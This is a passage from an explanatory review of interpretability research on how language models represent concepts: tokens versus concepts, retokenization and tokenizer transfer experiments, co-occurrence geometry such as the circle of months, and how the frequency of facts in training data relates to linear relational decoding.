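All these words have a token, so the test can't show that the method works for concepts that lack one. A harder test used 2,400 prompts that only hint at a multi-token concept, as the sentence about gravity does. The right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens, and for 54.5% with a related tool, the R-lens. The method failed most often at its first step, proposing candidate phrases. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, so the model usually had a representation that matched the phrase. These vectors also affect the model's answers, since swapping one concept's vector for another's shifted the answers in the expected direction.

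Some of the phrases concern truth. For example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" both to a consistent puzzle and to a version that contradicted itself. The method read out "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. No single token could have shown this difference.

### The missing seahorse emoji

A model can also represent something that its vocabulary has no way to write. In 2025, GPT-5, Claude and other models answered that a seahorse emoji exists, although there is none. When users asked for it, the models sometimes produced long loops of wrong emoji and corrections. Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) examined the problem with the logit lens, which scores the activations of earlier layers against the unembeddings as if they came from the last layer.

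To write an emoji, a model has to produce a final activation close to the vectors of that emoji's tokens. For a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, it produces roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji", much as in the word arithmetic with "king" and "queen". No token matches this combination, but the softmax always divides the full 100% of the probability among the existing tokens, so the model writes a similar emoji, such as a fish or a horse. The model then reads that emoji as part of the text, where it is plainly not a seahorse, and its next attempt fails for the same reason.

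The model's concept of a seahorse is intact, and it can write the word. But it lacks correct information about which emoji exist, which suggests that the error comes from the training data. Vogel suggests that models may have learned the mistake from the many people who make it. They may also have generalised, reasonably, from the other sea animals that do have an emoji. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

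### Teaching a model new words

Researchers can add a missing token to a model's vocabulary. *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need such new words, or neologisms, because models form concepts that no human word fits. For example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that surprised experts, and people still have no name for the idea behind it. Researchers have also extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues expect a model's concept to differ from the human one even when a word such as "sentiment" seems to fit, and they think the familiar word hides the difference.

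Hewitt and colleagues accept that long descriptions in existing words may be able to capture any concept, but argue that such descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, there would be no "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are useful, but a weaker one for the claim in their title. They also reject the view that larger models will come to share human concepts, arguing that the concepts of superhuman systems are likely to differ even more from ours.

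In their experiments, they added one token to Google's Gemma and trained only its embedding, so the model behaved as before whenever the new word was absent. The training data were preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contained the word. Gemma never complied when asked in plain English for answers of 600 to 1,000 words, but it often did when the prompt used a word trained for length. Another word made answers more varied. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it kept choosing 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses found the target only about 20% of the time. With the new word, it found the target substantially more often.

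Both words teach the model a human concept. Hewitt and colleagues also tried to capture one of the model's own concepts, by training a new word for "good" on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. When prompted with the new word, Gemma rated its "extremely good" answers at 3.8 out of 5 on average and its "extremely not good" ones at 3.2. The word therefore had some of the intended meaning and worked with "not", which was absent from its training. But the difference is small, and human language can already describe a preference for effusive answers.

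In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes a later experiment with a new word trained on very short answers. When asked for synonyms, Gemma offered "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when the researchers asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." This was closer to the trained style than what it wrote when asked for a single sentence. An existing token did capture the learned concept, though no English speaker would have picked it. A person and a model can therefore use the same word for different concepts.

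In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new embedding on definitions alone. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations (fluent but unsupported answers) and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token. They adjusted only that token's embedding until Llama 3.1 predicted the paragraphs as well as possible. Then they asked the model 1,000 factual questions under different instructions.

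| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| Do not generate [new token] | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| Generate [new token] | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| Do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |
| Same, with all 20 paragraphs in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% |

One vector had about the same effect as 20 paragraphs, so definitions can give a token a usable meaning. But the ordinary word worked in much the same way. None of the instructions against hallucination made the model more accurate on the questions it answered. It mostly answered fewer questions, losing correct answers as well as false ones. The model evidently could not use a concept of hallucination to tell which of its own answers were false.

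### Rewarding meanings instead of tokens

Standard training rewards only the exact next token, so a synonym counts as a wrong answer. After "practice the following sun", a model may give "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. If the text continues with "safety", training lowers the probability of "protection". Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, add a reward for predicting the right meaning. They used language models and a lexical database to collect words that can replace each other in context, and grouped them into 9,061 concepts, one of which contains "safety", "protection" and "security". During training, each token's probability counts towards the concepts it belongs to, and part of the reward is for predicting the right concepts rather than the exact word.

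They applied this extra training to nine models with 1 to 8 billion weights. On new text, these models gave suitable synonyms 2.2 to 3.1 times as much probability as models given the same amount of standard training. Scores rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points on science questions and by 0.5 to 1.0 points on classifying sentiment, emotion and toxicity, with no clear change on common-sense tasks. The models became slightly worse at prediction over all tokens.

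The higher scores may have little to do with synonyms. When Zheng and Shani gave the exact word extra weight at the same positions, the models did about as well on these tasks, though they gave the synonyms less probability. The evidence is stronger that a training target can change how a model divides probability among synonyms without changing its vocabulary.

The vocabulary limits where the method applies, because a position in the text qualifies only if the original word and at least one synonym are single tokens. Zheng and Shani also labelled only a small share of words, so the concept reward was active at 0.15% to 0.24% of training positions. Falcon3 has about 24,000 single-token words that belong to a concept, compared with about 15,000 in Llama, and it yielded almost twice as many usable positions from the same held-out documents.

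## What happens to a model's concepts when its tokens are changed

Researchers have changed language models' tokens by splitting the input text differently for an already trained model, training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers, and replacing a trained model's vocabulary. If concepts depend on tokens, all three changes should disrupt them. Most of these experiments measure test scores, which are only indirect evidence about concepts. A model's score may stay the same even though the internal directions that represent its concepts have changed, or fall because the model can no longer write an answer that it still represents correctly.

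### Splitting the same text differently

A tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, and this split is called the canonical tokenization. The vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, "cat" could also be split into *c* and *at*, or into three single letters. These non-canonical tokenizations almost never appear in a model's training data.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, used 20 benchmarks to test three models that had been post-trained to follow instructions. They split the prompts into tokens either at random or character by character, and measured how much of its usual score each model kept.

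| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages overstate how much the weaker models kept, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, random splits lowered OLMo 2's accuracy from 77.0% to 39.6%. OLMo 2 kept about half of its score but only 28% of its lead over guessing. Qwen 2.5 fell just from 86.4% to 84.6%, so it could still access the concepts it needed from token sequences it had hardly ever seen.

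Unusual splits even helped with some tasks. When Llama 3.1 received code as single characters, its accuracy at identifying what the code does rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right (8|492|079|913) instead of from the left (849|207|991|3). The weights were the same, so the model already had the ability and its usual tokens limited its accuracy.

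The base version of Llama 3.1, which has only learned to continue text, could repeat an oddly split word 90.8% of the time, about as often as the post-trained version (92.0%). Base models can still seem to fail completely when answering a request. Given a recipe request split into single characters, one began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues also showed both versions of Llama 3.1 a misspelled word next to a correctly spelled word with an unusual split, and asked which was misspelled. The base version was right 48.2% of the time and the post-trained version 55.8%, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

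The models therefore recognise the word but also treat it as misspelled. A base model continues in the same misspelled style, while a post-trained model has learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like. When Zheng and colleagues post-trained a smaller Llama model themselves, it learned to do this only if the training data marked where the question ended and the answer began.

The effect of changing a model's tokens also depends on the language. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. Random splits lowered scores by an average of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. Most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with about as many tokens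 as the canonical one, so the extra length of the split text is not the main reason for it. They left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters.

Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3 on English science questions, each repeated 30 times with varied splits. Averaged over all languages, its accuracy on randomly split questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But its accuracy on canonically split questions also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so random splits still lowered its accuracy by about 8.6% in relative terms. After training on 30 canonical copies of each question instead, the drop was 9.4%. Training on varied splits kept the model from becoming more dependent on its usual tokens, but did not make it less dependent than before.

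### What different splits do to the activations

*TokDrift* (2025) directly compared a model's activations on computer programs before and after changing the style of names or the spacing, which changes the tokens but not what the program does. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was almost 0 at the input, rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, and dropped again at the last layer. This fits the evidence on detokenization, in that the model assembles similar meanings from different tokens and its final activations have to select particular tokens again.

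Splitting the same text into different tokens does not produce exactly the same activations in the middle of the model. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) ran programming prompts through OLMo 2, splitting each one in several ways and using prompts with typos as a comparison. The activations for the different splits clustered together but still encoded differences between them. Such differences can affect what a model writes, as Busigin and Pinter found for split words.

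Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether the differences affect meaning. They compared the final activation of a sentence with those of sentences in another language, where the closest match should be its translation. Canonical splits gave the highest accuracy in all three models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally lost less than other languages when split into characters, and Thai was the most sensitive. The model doesn't have to write anything in this test, so the loss must come from the representation. However, Ghosh and Jyothi used the last layer, where *TokDrift* also found lower similarity, and the middle layers may preserve more of the meaning.

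Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, argue that models can mistake a different tokenization of a word for a different word. In more than 11,000 trials, they asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes a model wrote the same word again with different tokens, such as *un*, *bel* and *ievable* instead of the single token for "unbelievable". In one prominent type of case, the two tokens differ only in whether they include the space before the word. However, a model could also produce the same output by copying the word after failing to find a replacement.

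### Identical models with different tokenizers

A model that reads unusual splits is working with tokens it was not trained on, so it is fairer to train a separate model with each tokenizer. Existing models such as Llama and Qwen have different tokenizers, but they also differ in design and training data. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 14 models of about a billion weights that differ only in their tokenizers. All of them learned from the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, and tokens shared between vocabularies started with the same random embeddings. The vocabularies range from 259 entries, essentially the single bytes, to over 256,000.

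The accompanying benchmark has about 5,000 items. It starts from simple questions such as "The capital of France is", with 40 general questions in each of the five languages and 64 on maths and science. Native speakers changed these in realistic ways, for example by adding typos or leaving out accents. Altıntaş and colleagues report accuracy loss as a share of the model's original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% drop. Each tokenizer in the table has the name of the model or program it comes from.

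| Change to the text | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative Unicode letters | 53% | 11% (XGLM) | 61% (Comma, mBERT) |
| Optional accent marks, not English | 44% | 33% (TokenMonster) | 55% (Llama 3.2) |
| Foreign keyboard or Latin script, not English | 31% | 23% (TokenMonster) | 36% (Qwen 3) |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | 28% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 43% (Tekken) |
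| Typos and other noise, not English | 21% | 18% (three tokenizers) | 25% (Gemma 2, Aya) |
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 11% | 4% (ByT5) | 18% (Tekken) |

The tokenizers differ most clearly on scientific notation and accent marks. Results for decorative letters range widely only because one tokenizer, XGLM, converts them to ordinary letters before they reach the model. All the others lost between 51% and 61%. Typos in languages other than English hurt every model by a similar amount.

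TokenMonster had the smallest average drop in accuracy, 17%, compared with 22% to 27% for the rest, although its 32,000 tokens come from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it splits words more consistently, for example by treating "hello" the same with and without a space before it. But TokenMonster's model was also less accurate on the unchanged questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall before it reached the level of guessing.

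Besides the tokenizer, the one unavoidable difference between the models is the amount of text they were trained on. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is 100 gigabytes of text for the byte tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount did not explain the differences in robustness. Model size also made little difference. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights had average drops of 26%, 26% and 22%.

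The tokenizer therefore affects how stable a model's answers are when the wording changes. *TokSuite* reveals less about whether the tokenizer affects which facts a model learns, because Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that most of the models could answer. They also compared the models' answers rather than their activations. The tokenizers differ in several ways at once, such as vocabulary size and the treatment of spaces, so the results can't show which difference matters most.

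### Giving a trained model a new vocabulary

Replacing a trained model's tokenizer is called tokenizer transfer. The usual method is distillation, in which the version with the new tokenizer (the student) learns to imitate the old model (the teacher). If both used the same tokens, the student could copy the teacher's probability for each one, but here the two models assign probabilities to different sets of tokens, so the probabilities can't be matched one to one.

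*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) solves this by finding stretches of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both models. Suppose the teacher has a single token for "lowest" and gives it a probability of 6%, while the student writes it as *low* and *est*. The student matches the teacher if

P(*low*) × P(*est* after *low*) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

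Training adjusts the student until its probabilities for such stretches of text agree with the teacher's. The student can also learn to match the teacher's activations at the end of each stretch. In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities byte by byte instead, and found that neither their method nor earlier ones brought consistent gains across benchmarks.

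Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, adapted Google's Gemma 3 12B to Ukrainian by adding more than 80,000 tokens, so that the average token covers about one and a half times as much Ukrainian text as before. They trained only the new tokens' embeddings, to match the old model's attention outputs at layer 12 of 34. The outputs are compared over stretches of text that are usually about a word long. The table compares this method with two alternatives. The first column shows accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and the second shows how closely translations and summaries match reference texts.

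| Version | Multiple choice | Translation and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.18 | 12.68 |
| New embeddings estimated from similar tokens | 42.96 | 2.07 |
| Then trained to predict the next token | 73.78 | 8.72 |
| Trained instead to match the old attention outputs | 77.27 | 11.81 |

With the same seven hours of training, matching the old model's internal workings was more effective than learning from text alone. The experiment shows that new tokens can be connected to the layers that process concepts without changing those layers. The model had more trouble writing with the new tokens than reading them. Its score for translating long documents into Ukrainian fell from 14.4 to 8.7, while its score for translating them into English rose slightly. Results were also weaker for a smaller Gemma model with 4 billion weights. Its average score across Arabic, German, Japanese and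 Swahili fell from 58.3 to 55.2 on multiple choice, and from 10.8 to 6.1 on translation and summaries.

### Converting a model to bytes

Byteification is a more drastic form of tokenizer transfer, in which a trained model learns to read and write single bytes. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B this way, with less than 1% of the training that a new model typically needs. In their design, a small network groups the bytes into patches, the original model processes the patches, and a second small network turns the result back into bytes.

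Bolmo is a model that reads bytes, converted from an older model that read tokens. The first stage of training froze the old model and taught small networks to imitate its tokenizer by grouping bytes into patches. The patches soon ended where the old tokens had ended, with over 99% accuracy, and the training pushed the activations after four layers towards those of the old model. The second stage trained everything together. Bolmo also keeps the old tokens' embeddings and adds them to the vectors for the bytes. Its main network therefore still receives something close to the old tokens, which makes Bolmo a weak test of whether concepts can do without tokens.

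Bolmo scored 75.1 on understanding characters, compared with 56.0 for Olmo 3, partly because its training data included spelling exercises. It scored lower than Olmo 3 on science questions (65.5 against 66.3) and maths (48.9 against 55.3). Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the additional training in general rather than to the use of bytes.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the old representations survived. Minixhofer and colleagues took the weight changes that post-training had made to Olmo 3's layers and added them to Bolmo's, without further training. Bolmo's instruction-following score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the post-trained Olmo 3's (66.9%). Weight changes learned in one model are unlikely to help another unless both use their activations in much the same way.

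No published study seems to have tested whether a particular concept is represented the same way after a model's tokens are changed, for instance by using a truth or politeness direction from Olmo 3 to steer Bolmo. Bolmo and the Ukrainian version of Gemma have activations similar to those of their original models, but they were trained to match them. This shows that a model can recover its old representations with new tokens, but not that it would do so without that training.

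In *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026), Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B to read bytes without grouping them into patches. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, so the network takes a separate step for every byte. They then trained all its weights on encyclopedia articles and text generated by the original model. The original model had received 99.4% of Chinese characters in tokens larger than a byte, so it had almost no practice in reading them byte by byte. The converted model predicted English as well as the original within 100 training steps, but needed nearly the whole training run to catch up in Chinese.

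Partway through training, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on twelve technical terms such as "gradient descent". It couldn't translate any of them from English into Chinese, but when asked about them in English and told to answer in Chinese, it was correct for eleven. They conclude that the model still had the concepts but had lost the link between them and the Chinese words. After more training, it translated all twelve correctly. The test is small, but it separates a concept from its written form more clearly than a benchmark score does.

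When the finished byte model answered without reasoning first, Zhang and colleagues found no detectable difference from the original on four of seven benchmarks, which covered maths, programming and general knowledge. It lost about 4 to 6 points on a Chinese exam and on following instructions. Its spelling scores rose from 75.2% to 84.0% in English and from 81.6% to 93.9% in Chinese. When both models reasoned first, their English spelling scores were closer, at 89.4% and 91.2%, so the original tokens had made spelling harder but not impossible.

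The byte model also lost facts about Chinese characters:

| Task | Original | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the character that sounds the same | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| Counting a character's strokes | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Giving a character's pronunciation | 98.0% | 91.5% |

Reasoning before answering did not bring these facts back, even though the training data included a dictionary with the pronunciations of 12,126 characters. Zhang and colleagues think the model has to relearn such facts because they were tied to the character's old token. Meaning may be easier to recover because the surrounding sentence gives clues to what a word means, but rarely to how many strokes a character has.

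## How co-occurrence and frequency in training text shape concepts

Co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other, is the simplest clue that surrounding text gives to a word's meaning. It helps explain the shapes of some concepts, such as the circle in which models arrange the months. The more often pairs such as "France" and "Paris" appear together, the more likely a model is to store the link between countries and capitals in a simple form.

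### From word counts to vectors

Raw counts are misleading because a common word such as "the" appears near everything. Researchers therefore compare the count for a pair of words with what chance would produce. If P(i) is the share of the text that consists of word i, and P(i, j) is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j, their pointwise mutual information is

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

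Suppose "ski" makes up 0.1% of a text and "winter" 0.2%. If the words occurred independently, they would form 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002 of all nearby pairs. If their actual share is three times as high, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. PMI is 0 when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and negative when they appear together less often.

Word2vec, one of the early programs that turned words into vectors, learns only from such pairs. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of it exactly. Given the statistics of a text and the training settings, they could calculate the final embeddings without training anything. The embeddings depend on a table M with one row and one column per word:

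M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½ [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

Its entries are close to the PMI but always lie between −2 and 2. For "ski" and "winter", the entry is (6 − 2) / (½ (6 + 2)) = 1.

The embeddings encode the leading eigenvectors of this table, with one coordinate for each eigenvector. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying M by it gives the same list times a constant, the eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue marks a pattern that accounts for much of the co-occurrence in the text. Each eigenvector is scaled to length 1, and a word's coordinate is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. An embedding with 300 dimensions therefore keeps the 300 strongest patterns and drops the rest.

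A toy example with the four seasons shows how this can produce a shape. Suppose each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The same holds for (0, 1, 0, −1), and the other two eigenvalues are 0. Scaled to length 1, the two eigenvectors have entries of 1/√2, 0 and −1/√2, and multiplying by √2 turns these into 1, 0 and −1. This puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the calculation used only how often their names appear together.

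### The shapes of months, years and places

Large language models also arrange the months in a circle. They place historical years along a curved line, and a linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from their activations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace all three patterns to a regularity they call translation symmetry. For months, this means that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. January and March co-occur about as often, relative to chance, as June and August do. Counts from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia fit this well, and co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

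If a cycle has this symmetry, its eigenvectors have to be waves. Let x be a month's position in the year, running from −1 to 1. Apart from a constant factor, the month's coordinates are then

a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …

with aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)]

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls with the interval. The first two coordinates go round once a year and draw the circle. The next two go round twice a year, but more weakly. With σ = 1, their amplitude is about half that of the first pair. In three dimensions, they bend the circle into a saddle, like the rim of a Pringle. The formula also fits the 365 dates of the year when each date counts as one word.

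A timeline has two ends, so the predicted curve for years is open. For the US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends on the distance between states, and calculated wave patterns that vary slowly across the map. A linear probe works because adding a few of these patterns together approximates a state's position.

They compared the predictions to word embeddings and to the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The predicted and observed shapes matched well overall, and the exceptions have identifiable causes.

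| Concept | Predicted shape | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Closed loop | "May" is out of place in word embeddings |
| Years | Open curve with ripples | Kinks at the two world wars in word embeddings; in Gemma, years with the same last digits resemble each other |
| US states | Curved map | In Gemma, the strongest pattern separates two-token names from the rest |

"May" is out of place because it is also a verb. The same happens in Gemma when the prompt is just the word, but if the prompt begins "The month of the year is", the month moves back towards the circle through the layers. The kinks come from the training text, since Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars. The other two exceptions come from tokens. Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 all end in the same two tokens. Its strongest pattern for the states picks out names such as "West Virginia"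 and "New York", and is unrelated to geography. The same activations therefore show the effects of both the tokenizer and the training data.

Co-occurrence can also produce categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that records that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer in this hierarchy appear together more often. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". From this they proved that the leading eigenvectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. In a small set of organisms, the second eigenvector separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma 2B's unembeddings show the same order.

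Park and colleagues require that steering one concept leave others unchanged, which also puts the difference between birds and fish at right angles to the direction for animals. Nava and Wyart get approximate right angles from word counts alone and also find them in word2vec, which suggests that no special mechanism for categories is necessary.

### Removing the link between the months

The months still formed a circle in the correct order after Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often they appear together. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance level, then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table of counts rather than the text, so all other counts stayed the same. The dot products between the months' vectors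 closely matched the deleted co-occurrences.

Other words still carry information about the order of the months. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". When the researchers reduced the vocabulary to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months still came out in order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months no longer came out in order.

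To explain this, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many words at once. The probability of word i at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where tᵢ is the word's peak season and g is a hump that is highest at zero. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of two words then depends only on the gap between their peaks, so translation symmetry follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed.

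The toy example can show why the shape is so robust. Suppose we set all sixteen entries between the four seasons to 0, and add other words that follow the original pattern, both with the seasons and with each other. "Ski", for instance, has an entry of 1 with "winter" and −1 with "summer" and "beach". If we keep the two leading eigenvectors, the seasons return to their circle:

| Extra words per season | Radius of the seasons' circle |
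|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

With a hundred extra words per season, the deleted entries hardly matter, because the eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words while the number of deleted entries stays fixed. In the real test, the months account for 144 of 625 million entries. The embedding must also have fewer dimensions than there are words, because otherwise it could store the deleted values individually. A smaller embedding can store only patterns that many words share.

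The circle therefore depends on the training text but not on any single statistic in it. Similarly, Karkada and colleagues note that word arithmetic still works after every sentence containing both "king" and "queen" is removed. This complicates the test of changing the data to see whether a concept changes, because a concept that survives the deletion of the most obviously relevant sentences may still come entirely from the data. The result also weakens the distinction between concepts that depend on data and concepts that mirror the world. The seasons shape what people write about all year round, and the model can recover the calendar from almost any large sample of that writing. But the calendar it recovers reflects how people write about time, including the bulge at the world wars.

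The proofs and the removal test concern word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models, but three findings suggest that some of the results also apply to language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis to models trained to predict the next token, and again finds concepts among the leading patterns of the training statistics. Barez and colleagues report that language models learn simple statistics, such as which tokens follow each other, before more complex ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that the average attention between tokens correlates strongly with their co-occurrence, which could explain how co-occurrence statistics affect every layer.

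Co-occurrence explains less later in training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) followed models trained on child-directed speech as they learned to connect a token for something in the surroundings with the separate token for the word that names it. Their early progress tracked how often the two tokens appeared together, but their later gains diverged from this frequency. Pair counts also don't fully explain the "May" example, since Gemma uses the rest of the sentence to distinguish which "May" is meant.

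### Facts as linear maps

Months and categories are concepts that many words share. A fact such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" connects just two things, a subject (Miles Davis) and an object (the trumpet), through a relation (playing an instrument). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from one to the other. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject in an intermediate layer, and o the final activation, from which the model writes the object. Many layers of complicated computation lie between them, but for some relations a simple formula approximates the whole process:

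o ≈ W s + b

This formula, called a linear relational embedding, uses the same matrix W and vector b for every musician. To find W, the researchers measured how a small change in each entry of s changes each entry of o for eight example subjects, then averaged the results. Because the average underestimates the size of the changes, they multiplied W by a constant.

They scored the formula in two ways. Faithfulness is how often it gives the same next token as the model itself. Causality is how often the formula, run backwards, can change the model's answer. Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so to make the model give the same answer for Miles Davis, the researchers calculated the necessary change in s:

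Δs = W⁻¹ (o_guitar − o_trumpet)

If W doubled the first entry of a vector and left the second alone, and the difference between guitar and trumpet were (−4, 1), the change would be (−2, 1). They added Δs to the activation for Miles Davis and counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the model's top prediction. (In practice, they used an approximate inverse, because inverting W exactly amplifies noise.)

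The formula reproduced the answers for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. It failed for other relations, such as the chief executive of a company, even though Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model got right. The model evidently stores or retrieves these facts in a more complicated way.

This difference may affect how broadly a model generalizes. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compares relations that a pretrained model recalls equally well. After further training on a new relation, the model could extend what it had learned to new subjects if the answers to the old relation were linearly readable from its representations of the subjects. If they were not, the model might recall the old facts but be unable to build on them.

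### How often a model has to see a fact

Whether a relation is linear may depend on how often it appears in the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25 factual relations. They used OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public, and searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 subjects and objects. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same stretch of training text, whether or not the text stated the fact.

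The average number of co-occurrences in a relation correlated strongly with its causality score, at r = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. Counting only the subjects gave 0.66, and counting only the objects gave 0.59. So it seems to matter most that the two appear together. Above a certain average count, the causality score was consistently above 0.9:

| Model | Weights | Average co-occurrences needed |
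|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |

Merullo and colleagues checked eight versions of the OLMo models saved during training, from 41 billion tokens onwards. Relations that passed the threshold early in training were already linear at that point, so the number of exposures mattered more than the stage of training. The smallest model needed the most exposures, although three models are too few to establish a rule about size. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, and some relations became linear below them.

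A model can answer questions about a relation accurately even when the relation's linear form is weak. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together just 21 times on average. The reverse also happened at one point during training, when the relation between foods and their countries had a causality score of 65% but the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

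The link between frequency and linearity is strong enough that linearity can help estimate how often a term occurs in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to make this estimate from the faithfulness and causality scores and the language model's confidence. On relations it had not seen, about 70% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. They then applied a version fitted on OLMo to GPT-J, which was trained on different text. The estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% when using only GPT-J's confidence and accuracy.

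The accuracy of individual estimates varies a lot. For Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, the estimate was 59 occurrences and the true number was 48. For the constellation Boötes, the estimate was 974,550 and the true number was 2,817. Estimates of how often a subject and object appear together were barely better than always guessing the average. This is a little surprising, because co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality, but that correlation is between averages for whole relations and may be a poor guide to any single pair.

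### Whether frequency is the cause

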